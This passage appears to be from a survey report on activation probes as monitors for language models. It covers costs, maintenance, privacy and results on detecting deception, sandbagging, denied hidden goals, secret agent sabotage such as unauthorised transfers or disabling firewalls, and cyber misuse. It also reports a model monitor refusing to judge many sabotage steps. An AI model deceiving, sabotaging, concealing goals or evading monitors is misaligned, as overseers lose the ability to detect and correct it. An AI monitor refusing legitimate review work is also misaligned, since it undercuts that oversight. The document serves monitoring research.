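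GPU prices have little effect on the total cost at this scale. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 to $2.35, between October 2025 and March 2026. A similar rise in Runpod's price would add $35. The labelling price is a bigger uncertainty because it is a year old. Labelling 50 answers first would cost about $35 and give a current price.

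Two thousand training answers are probably enough to train a linear probe. Obeso and colleagues used that many for each of three models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used about 25,000 examples and reached 0.854. Having a person check the labels is worth the money, though. In the original study, a person agreed with 84% of 50 labels, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Checking 200 labels would narrow that range to about ten points.

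Reusing public labels would save most of the money. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own. A team could therefore run the released answers through its own model and pay only for 500 new test labels, which would bring the total down to about $1,116.

For other properties, the cost of labels varies widely. Researchers who gave the model a secret instruction already know the label. But if a doctor has to spend ten minutes labeling each of 3,000 answers at $100 an hour, the labels cost $50,000.

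### What is worth building?

A labelled dataset is probably the most useful thing a small team can release, because it can remain useful after people stop using the model the team studied. Other people can run a newer model on the same text, collect its activations, and train a new probe within hours. If the team publishes the error rate of the labels, others can also tell how high a probe could reasonably score. A high score on the dataset doesn't show that a probe will work on real traffic, since the team chose the texts. If the labels come from one language model, probes may learn that model's mistakes.

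Replicating a finding takes less work than the original research because the right layer, prompt and measure are already known. If the replication succeeds on a different model, it shows that the finding isn't specific to the first model or to one laboratory's code. Failure is harder to interpret. In the introspection experiment, for example, the model, the precision and the injection code all differed from the original. Where the original model's weights are available, repeating the result on that model first would separate a mistake in the code from a real difference between models.

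A viewer that colours each token by its probe score takes perhaps a week to build, and it is very good for finding shortcuts the probe has learned. If every date gets a high score, whether or not it is correct, the probe has learned to detect dates. But people tend to remember striking examples and overlook ordinary ones, so a viewer can't give an error rate. Showing randomly chosen texts by default helps.

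An adapter that makes a tool work with a new model saves time for everyone who studies that model. Undercurrent's roadmap, for example, includes adapters for SGLang and llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on personal computers. Tests against the original model can show that an adapter returns the right numbers for the versions tested, but not whether probes or features found in older models also exist in the new one.

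Few people independently audit released probes, although doing so needs no new method. For the hallucination probe, an auditor could write 500 prompts on a subject missing from the training data, have people check the labels, and measure both error rates at a fixed threshold. It would make sense to include false relationships between real things, such as a real scientist and a real academy with the wrong year of election, because Obeso and colleagues name such relational errors as the main weakness of their approach. At $0.70 per answer plus the same human check, the labels would cost about $1,017. A poor result would be a clear warning to anyone using the probe, but a good one would apply only to that subject and that version of the model, and would be far from enough evidence to rely on the probe's alarms.

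### Keeping the software working

Maintaining a monitoring tool can take more work than building the first version. Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* reports that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or about 64 a day. They have released a new version every two weeks since November 2025. Most changes don't affect activations, but any of them can break a monitoring tool that relies on vLLM's internal code.

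Undercurrent deals with this by accepting only vLLM 0.28 and checking the version when it starts. Pinning the version keeps the numbers stable, but the server misses later fixes and support for new models. Khatri also wrote about 13,600 lines of tests for 10,800 lines of library code, which suggests that much of the work goes into catching breakage.

Upgrading on release day also has risks. In May 2026, vLLM 0.20.0 reached users with one bug that broke gpt-oss when it ran on more than one Nvidia Blackwell GPU and another that made DeepSeek V4 much slower. The developers released two emergency patches within days and have since added nightly tests of speed and accuracy. Luu notes that losses of accuracy are easy to miss because the server still returns a well-formed reply even when the answer is wrong.

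A team should also pin the versions of the packages that vLLM depends on. The vLLM developers' own tests once passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, with no relevant change to their code, because the build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU code. If testing an upgrade takes one day, following every vLLM release takes 26 days a year, while upgrading once a quarter takes four. Quarterly upgrades suit most small teams, with security fixes applied sooner.

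The funding for this work is small compared with how many people depend on it. In 2025, the TransformerLens project asked for donations on the funding site Manifund to build the TransformerBridge system that became version 3.0. It requested $10,000 for two months of work by the developer Bryce Meyer and $3,000 for a second contributor. The full goal of $30,000 would have supported Meyer through the rest of the year. Neel Nanda, who created the library, paid for the first two months. According to a supporter's comment, more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens at the time, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Meyer later reported full-time funding through the end of the year, but a library that depends on one or two people and short grants could still fall behind quickly. Before building on a small tool, a team should check how recently its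 developers have updated it and whether the team could maintain its own copy.

### The privacy of stored activations

Activations from real conversations need at least as much protection as the text. Deleting the text but keeping the activations doesn't make the data anonymous. In a Llama model, each token's embedding is a row in a public table, so anyone with the weights can look up the exact words. Later layers are harder to read but still reveal a lot. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, a model that saw only descriptions of activations could often tell a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. vLLM's built-in extraction also saves the token IDs in the same file as the activations, and these IDs convert directly back into text.

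Probe scores can be sensitive too. A high score from a self-harm probe next to a customer's name is a kind of health information, and the score may be wrong.

Undercurrent's logs record the size and number format of each activation rather than its contents, and the component that sends results to other servers removes prompt text by default. Khatri recommends that operators tell users what they monitor and keep the data only as long as they need it. The project's documentation also discourages using Undercurrent for secret surveillance or to infer sensitive personal traits.

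For many monitors, the safest choice is to compute the score on the server and discard the vector immediately. A team that needs stored activations for training can use public or synthetic text, as all the projects above did. If it has to use real conversations, it should store a request ID with every vector so that it can find and delete a person's activations when that person asks.

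## How well do activation monitors perform in demanding tests?

Researchers have tested activation monitors on a model that conceals insider trading, on conversations about medical and financial decisions, on agents that secretly sabotage their work, and on requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes usually reach AUROCs above 0.9, but at a false-positive rate of 1% they catch between 43% and 99% of cases. All of these probes detect something their developers chose in advance, which is easier than the open-ended search for hidden behaviour in AuditBench.

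### Deception by Llama-3.3-70B

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. One training set paired statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another used replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

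The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

The Apollo team cautioned that the probes partly respond to the topic of deception. An honest conversation about fraud could therefore set off more false alarms than one about cooking, and a false positive rate measured on ordinary chat would not reflect this. Von Klinski and colleagues found that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions can also fail when true and false answers follow the same character prompt. The Apollo results are good evidence that a linear probe can detect deception in a few specific scenarios, but much weaker evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

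### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues used the same Llama model to look for high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o wrote the training data, but the 6,461 test examples came from six existing datasets, which include medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, but human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

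The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Larger language models prompted to classify the same conversations did better. At a 1% false positive rate, the best text monitor caught 55% of the high-stakes conversations and the best probe caught 43%. The researchers consider both detection rates too low for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users.

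The probes' main advantage is cost. They need about a million times less computation than the text monitors of similar accuracy. A rough calculation for an attention probe, which compares each activation with two learned vectors, gives a similar figure:

```
probe:             2 vectors × 8,192 numbers × 2 operations = 32,768 per token
12B text monitor:  12 billion parameters × 2 operations     = 24 billion per token
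ratio:             about 730,000
```

This assumes that Llama is already running to answer the user, so producing its activations takes no extra compute. It also leaves out the overhead of getting the activations out of the serving engine, which can be much larger than the overhead of the probe itself.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting, taken from the test datasets' development sets, improved the probes a lot. With more of these examples, the probes beat the best prompted text monitor.

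A single word or phrase could still make the probe misclassify a conversation. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes made it classify high-stakes conversations as low-stakes.

### Sabotage in long agent tasks

An AI agent's work is much harder to judge than a single reply because it may take dozens of steps, most of them harmless. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested probes on agents that had a secret second task. The team avoided having to define deception by training the probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false.

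The training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. About three quarters consist of an existing conversation followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Another 18% include lies that models told in games of deception, under pressure or on instruction. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports a tool's result. The lies contradict either the transcript or a well-known fact, so other teams can reuse the labels with different models. A check with Claude Fable 5 suggested that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

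The researchers compared four types of probe. The linear and small neural-network probes read one token at six layers and average the six scores. The other two, EFC and axial, read every token of the last exchange at all six layers together. EFC uses the average of the activations and how they vary together across tokens, while axial is a small transformer. For Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probes have about 25,000 parameters in total, EFC has 3.2 million and axial has 7.3 million.

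The test tasks came from two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In one SHADE-Arena task, an agent has to pay a user's friends their share of a holiday. In half of the runs, its system prompt also tells it to carry out a secret task, an unauthorised bank transfer. BashArena has longer system-administration tasks, with secret tasks such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. The researchers ran 700 SHADE-Arena episodes with each of nine models and about 3,140 BashArena episodes with each of the three largest.

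After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The monitor's score was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the first step that served the secret task. That step and all later ones counted as positives, and all other steps, including every step of honest runs, counted as negatives.

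The text monitors read what the agent had written and done, but not its reasoning or system prompt, and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The best probe's AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, and 0.980 compared with 0.976 on BashArena. The difference at a 1% FPR was much larger. The table shows results for BashArena, in which each self-monitor is another copy of the agent's model:

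| Agent | Caught by EFC probe | Caught by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Caught by self-monitor | AUROC, EFC and Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% | 0.980 and 0.976 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | none | 0.972 and 0.967 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% | 0.991 and 0.967 |

For Qwen, the probe and Haiku have almost the same AUROC, but the probe caught twice as many steps. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, including those with too many false alarms to be usable, so monitors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a low FPR.

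Part of the gap comes from how the text monitors give scores. Nemotron's self-monitor gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 1% unless it flagged nothing at all. Safety filters also blocked some requests to commercial models, and the researchers counted each block as the highest suspicion score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge about half of Qwen's sabotage steps and about 5% of the harmless ones. A text monitor with finer scores and no blocks might do considerably better.

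The probes also had access to activations that can reflect the secret instruction in the agent's system prompt, which the text monitors never saw. A probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that instruction, because harmless steps in the same runs counted as negatives. But the comparison doesn't show that probes would beat a text monitor that can read the agent's reasoning.

An exception to the probes' lead was Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, where GPT-6.1 Sol practically tied with the best probe. At a 1% false positive rate, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the sabotage steps and the probe caught 64.5%.

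A 1% FPR per step can still mean false alarms in many tasks. Honest Qwen runs on BashArena averaged about 78 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 78-step run would have a 54% chance of at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the real figure may be lower. Many of the honest tasks also look suspicious, since 610 of the 628 involve a database that the agent can reach only after changing the firewall's list of allowed addresses.

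### What did larger probes and more data add?

More training data improved the probes, though the gains were mostly small. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 examples raised the axial probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by 0.010 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.026 for Kimi K3. The linear probes gained 0.003 and 0.007, respectively. The largest gain was 0.175, for the small neural-network probe on Kimi K3. The researchers saw no clear sign that the improvement was levelling off.

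Data variety mattered less than quantity. The team trained 640 probes on different numbers of source groups while keeping the number of examples fixed. With 39,000 examples, using all 28 groups instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. A small team may therefore gain more by taking more examples from a few good sources than by adding many new ones, at least once it has tens of thousands of examples.

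Larger probes helped on some models but not on others. At a 1% false positive rate on SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 64.5% of Kimi K3's sabotage steps, compared with 16.4% for the linear probes. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes did better, catching 45.6% compared with 29.1% for the EFC probe.

All the probes did badly on the smallest models. The best one caught 14% of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-2B, 75% of those by the 27-billion-parameter model and 73% of those by the 397-billion-parameter model. These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because each model produced its own test runs. Still, a model that fits on one or two graphics cards seems large enough for useful work on this problem.

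Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the text monitors as needing orders of magnitude more compute than the probes. But their method needs more compute than an ordinary probe, because the model has to process the added question and both answers at every step. With Qwen, the chat template also removes the agent's earlier reasoning when the question is added, so the server can't reuse all of its stored keys and values and would probably have to process the visible transcript again.

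### Lies that the text cannot reveal

Probes could be more useful when a transcript doesn't contain enough information to identify a lie. To test this, the same researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two versions could give the same denial when only one was lying. They trained a new axial probe on FIBS for each version.

The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and only 0.63 for one that deliberately answered maths questions wrongly in English. At a 2% false positive rate, the share of lies caught ranged from 5% to 94%, with a median of 40%.

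A simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods, and the median share of lies caught was 39%. On the sabotage tasks, however, the best probes beat the simpler method at a 1% false positive rate. The simpler method needs no training data, which makes it a good first choice for building a lie detector for an open-weight model.

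The probe's results seem to depend on whether the hidden goal is active in the current conversation. One version of the model promoted a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. This would make the probe accurate in each conversation but unreliable for a pre-release audit, because the goal might not be active when the auditor asks about it.

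The maths result fits this explanation. When the previous turn contained an example of the model giving a wrong maths answer, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The researchers also noticed that this version tended to reason that it was "trained to" underperform, rather than that it was underperforming, which may have made the probe less accurate.

The team also tested the probes on political falsehoods by Qwen models and Kimi K3, using 90 questions on topics sensitive in China. All four probe types had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except Qwen3.5-2B. With thresholds set on separate FIBS data, the axial probe caught 86% to 100% of the false answers from the four larger Qwen models, at an FPR of at most 4%. On Qwen3.5-2B, the same procedure also flagged most of the honest answers. The results on the larger models are especially encouraging because the thresholds came from separate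 data, whereas in the sabotage tests they came from the test data itself.

### Cyber misuse of Gemini

Google DeepMind has published one of the fullest accounts of probes in a deployed product, Gemini. Gemini's weights are closed, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments, but probes on open-weight models are likely to have similar problems.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Security experts wrote or selected the short attacks, along with harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous breach happened. The ordinary requests came from real user traffic with personal information removed.

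Long inputs were the hardest test for the older probes. The researchers made these inputs, often more than 900,000 tokens long, by placing requests among code from public repositories. Gemini helped produce them, so they are less natural than the short inputs.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
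| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe (attention within ten-token windows) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe kept both error rates low after training only on short inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

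The difference between the selected probe and Gemini on long attacks is uncertain because it seems to rest on a small number of misses. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe would have missed seven and Gemini 14.

The probe and Gemini each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe raised fewer false alarms than Gemini on harmless security questions (6.7%, compared with 14.1%) but more on ordinary requests (0.7%, compared with 0.3%). It missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Gemini. The training set had only 41 examples of such attacks, so adding more might help.

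The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better probes. The best of the roughly 2,500 designs it tried performed about as well as the selected probe and also relied on maximum values across tokens.

Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, which shows that a large company considers probes practical. However, the error rates come from test sets rather than live use, and the study covers users' inputs but not Gemini's replies.

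### Combining a probe with a text monitor

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 alarms per million ordinary requests, too many for a company to block automatically without annoying users. A cascade reduces the problem by using the probe on every request and a language model only on the uncertain ones:

```
probe score at or below the lower threshold:   accept
probe score between the two thresholds:        ask the language model
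probe score at or above the upper threshold:   raise an alarm
```

In the Gemini study, the best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. (An appendix gives the share as about 3%.) The confidence intervals are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The saving is much clearer. If the probe costs a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, a cascade that sends on 8% of requests costs:

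```
0.0001 + 0.08 = 0.0801, or about 8% of the cost of checking everything with the language model
```

The language model accounts for nearly all of this cost, so making the probe even cheaper would save almost nothing. Another cascade in the study matched or beat Flash's accuracy at about one-fiftieth of its cost, which implies that it sent only about 2% of requests to the language model.

Cascades also worked for high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a text monitor and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, checking 40% of the conversations was as accurate as checking all of them. Even text monitors that were worse than the probe improved the combined result, presumably because they made different mistakes. The strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, gained no accuracy from the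 probe, but the cascade nearly matched it with much less computation.

Their method of choosing cases would need to change for real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score was near the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary harmless one, and the method would send the wrong cases to the text monitor. Fixed thresholds, as in the Gemini study, avoid this problem.

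A cascade misses any attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because it doesn't send that request to the language model. If the probe scores five of every 100 attacks below the threshold, the cascade can catch at most 95, however good the language model is. The lower threshold therefore needs to be low, even if that means the language model checks more harmless requests.

### How comparable are the tests?

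The studies measured quite different things, so their AUROCs can't rank the probes.

| Test | What counted as a positive | Where the test data came from | Could a careful reader tell from the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo deception probes | Deceptive replies | Scenarios by researchers, replies by Llama | Probably, in many cases |
| High-stakes probes | Conversations that could have serious consequences | Six existing datasets, labelled by GPT-4o | Yes |
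| FIBS, sabotage | Steps after a secret task began | Benchmark tasks, actions by the agents | Often |
| FIBS, hidden goals | False denials of a trained goal | Questions about the goal, replies by the trained models | No |
| Gemini cyber misuse | Requests for help with attacks | Security experts, user traffic and synthetic text | Yes, in principle |

What a probe can add depends on the property in the last column. Denamganaï proves that when the transcript settles whether something is true, the activations can't contain more information about it than the transcript does. The transcript settles whether a conversation is high-stakes, so a probe for this can use less compute than a text monitor or outperform a weak one, but it can't outperform an ideal reader of the transcript. When a model has a hidden goal, its activations can reveal information that the transcript doesn't.

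The sabotage tests are somewhere in between. For each type of secret task on BashArena, between 125 and 423 of Qwen's 628 runs contained a phrase such as "side task" or "penetration test" in the agent's visible text or commands. For Kimi K3, only 8 to 24 runs did. The EFC probe still did best on Kimi K3, so it can't have depended mainly on such phrases.

None of these studies shows that probes can withstand deliberate attempts to evade them. The agents in the sabotage tests also had explicit instructions to carry out the secret task. An agent that chose sabotage on its own might have different activations, and a probe that detects conflict between a secret instruction and the user's request could miss the sabotage.

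## What must be shown before a probe's alarms can be relied on?

A monitor that catches 80% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1% would be among the better ones in the tests so far. If it runs on a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 80 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 126 is real. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are.

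### Rare cases and false alarms

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If r is the share of cases that are harmful, then:

```
precision = r × TPR / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)
```

In the example, precision is 80 / 10,079, or 0.8%. For half of the alarms to be real at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to 0.008%, or eight false alarms per 100,000 harmless requests. None of the studies described so far had a test set large enough to measure a rate that low.

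*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) calculates the precision of several such detectors. They read records of the agents' tool calls instead of activations, but precision is calculated the same way for activation probes. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one.

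Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are harder to classify. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases in the test.

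Attacks usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that also included normal sessions. None of the evaluations varied this share to see what would happen if attacks were rarer.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, accounts for how rare harmful cases are. Under requirements it calls lenient, a useful monitor must miss at most 25% of harmful cases, and at least 70% of its alarms must be real when 8% of cases are harmful. A monitor that misses exactly 25% would need a false positive rate of 2.8% or less. None of the models met both requirements. Even if a monitor just met them, only 0.3% of its alarms would be real if one case in 10,000 were harmful.

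### Repeated checks of the same task

Many monitors check a task more than once, for example at every step an agent takes. If each check of a harmless task has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

| Checks per task | Tasks with a false alarm at 5% per check | At 1% per check | Rate per check that keeps the total at 5% |
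|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% | 0.3% |

Checks of the same task are rarely independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, without independence, a false-alarm rate of p per check over n checks could produce a rate per task anywhere between p and n × p (or 100%, if that is lower). The rate per task is p if the tasks that set off a false alarm do so at every check, and n × p if no task sets off more than one. A team therefore cannot calculate the rate per task from the rate per check alone, even if it has measured the rate per check precisely.

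Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured both rates. An AI agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and was told never to share it. A second agent kept asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a linear probe on Qwen3-32B read the activations at the last prompt token and predicted whether the output would contain the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of outputs in control runs, where nobody asked for the secret, would raise an alarm.

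On new runs, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the outputs in runs where the agent never gave in. These runs had a median of 23 scored outputs. If each output had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 69% of these runs would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms clustered in some of the runs. An operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would still have interrupted most of the runs in which it behaved well.

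Raghav then raised the threshold until about one in 20 of these runs had an alarm. At this setting, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaks. It could be useful for choosing which outputs to check again, but it would be a poor way to stop runs automatically.

It is better to choose the threshold per task from the start. Alfano, Stein and colleagues did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) for Iris Cyber Probe, which reads activations from Reflection AI's model Beam at every token. They adjusted the thresholds until at most 5% of harmless validation sessions raised any alarm, because one false alarm can interrupt an entire session. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data.

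The false-alarm rate varied a lot between kinds of traffic, although the thresholds stayed the same:

| Harmless test data | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Sessions similar to the validation data | 5.44% |
| 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| 750 single questions about cybersecurity | 5.73% |

A company whose customers mostly write ordinary software would get about a tenth as many false alarms as one whose customers work in security. Each would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

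A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. One text monitor in the same study, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions at the 5% setting. Alfano and colleagues note that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 1,200 false alarms in a million sessions.

### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

A team can set a probe's threshold so as to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate will stay below a given limit. This requires a minimum number of harmless cases, which is the same for any probe.

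Suppose the limit is α, and the team scores m harmless cases and uses the highest score as the threshold. Only scores above it will raise an alarm. Let t be the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases score below t. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so the probability for all of them is (1 − α)^m. The team needs this to be at most 5%:

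```
(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05
m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)
```

| False-alarm limit | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With the minimum number, the threshold has to be the highest score, which is usually stricter than necessary. On average, a new harmless case exceeds the highest of 59 earlier scores only 1.7% of the time, well under the 5% limit. The team therefore gives up some detection to make up for the small sample. With more cases, it can use a lower score. Gao gives the rule for finding the lowest one that still satisfies the limit, which takes a few lines of code:

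```python
from scipy.stats import beta

def certified_threshold(harmless_scores, limit, confidence=0.95):
    s = sorted(harmless_scores, reverse=True)
    m = len(s)
    ranks = [r for r in range(1, m + 1)
             if beta.ppf(confidence, r, m - r + 1) <= limit]
    return s[max(ranks) - 1] if ranks else float("inf")
```

For 100 harmless cases, the function returns the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. If there are too few cases, it returns infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This is better than using an arbitrary threshold, but the resulting false-positive rate of zero is not a success.

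The guarantee holds only if the cases are independent and come from the same population as the traffic the monitor will run on. Ten attempts at one task count as one case, and its score is the highest of the ten. Sixty conversations written from one template may provide little more evidence than one.

The cases also have to be new to the probe. When Raghav chose a per-run threshold on the probe's own training runs, the probe flagged 29% of well-behaved test runs instead of about 5%. A probe usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so harmless training examples get lower scores than harmless cases do in use.

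Finally, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises one also satisfies it.

### The Operational Validity Contract

Gao combines these requirements in an "Operational Validity Contract", a list of eight things a team must settle before anyone can say what a monitor's test result means. The right-hand column shows the choices for one of Gao's tests, which used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tools.

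| Field | What the team has to fix | Choice in the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor should detect or predict | Whether the agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | What a text monitor could see at the same moment | The full visible history, including the tool result |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
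| Timing | When the monitor reads its score | At the first model call after the tool result |
| Unit | The thing on which one alarm uses up the budget | One attack case, with ten attempts by the agent |
| Comparator | The competing method without activations | A classifier using words, tool names and forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Calibration | The data and the rule that set the threshold | Separate cases and the rule above |
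| Cost | Computing, review work and harm from wrong interventions | False alarms against attacks caught, with no price on either |

A probe can learn to detect something other than its intended target. Raghav's probe learned to detect that the agent was about to disclose the secret, whether or not this broke the rule. In new runs where the agent had just read the secret, 97% to 100% of disclosures crossed the threshold, both with and without permission. When the agent had not just read it, 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones crossed the threshold. An operator whose agents often share passwords legitimately would get many alarms that correctly detect a disclosure but don't help with security.

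The contract also separates three levels of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. *Representation accessibility*. A probe can read the property from activations on data it has not seen. A good AUROC is enough.
2. *Restricted predictive value*. Adding activations improves on a capable text-based method that had access to the same information at the same time, by more than chance could explain.
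3. *Alarm-policy validity*. A threshold fixed in advance stays within its false-alarm limit on new data and catches enough positive cases, with a test set large enough to tell. The team must also have stated what alarms and misses cost.

Most published probe results support the first level, and some support the second. An operator who wants to stop replies automatically needs the third.

### Four tests of the contract

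Gao applied the contract to four tasks. The first was recognising high-stakes conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' data. The second was predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request before it generated any text. The third was the AgentDojo test, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. The fourth was predicting whether a web agent would fail at its task, using a benchmark based on customer-management software.

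Gao used separate data to set thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, then measured the results on the test data. "Combined" monitors use both text and activations.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High stakes | Combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
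| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusal | Combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo | Combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Web agent | Activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

Activations clearly helped in the first two tasks. At the 5% limit, they raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% limit, the gain was only 4 points for refusals and was not distinguishable from zero for high-stakes conversations.

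Of the refusal test's 969 requests, 207 also appeared in the training data. This overlap doesn't explain the gain, because using activations still raised the share caught at the 5% limit from 62.3% to 70.7% on the 762 new requests.

Neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both limits. That figure is a choice, as the paper says, and an operator might accept 70%. The high-stakes monitor probably fell short partly because its calibration set had only 69 independent harmless cases. With so few, the threshold for the 5% false-alarm limit had to be the highest score among them, and the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%. The refusal monitor had a larger calibration set, but its detection rate stayed below 80% even with a less cautious way of choosing the 5% threshold.

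### How an AUROC of 0.92 can catch nothing

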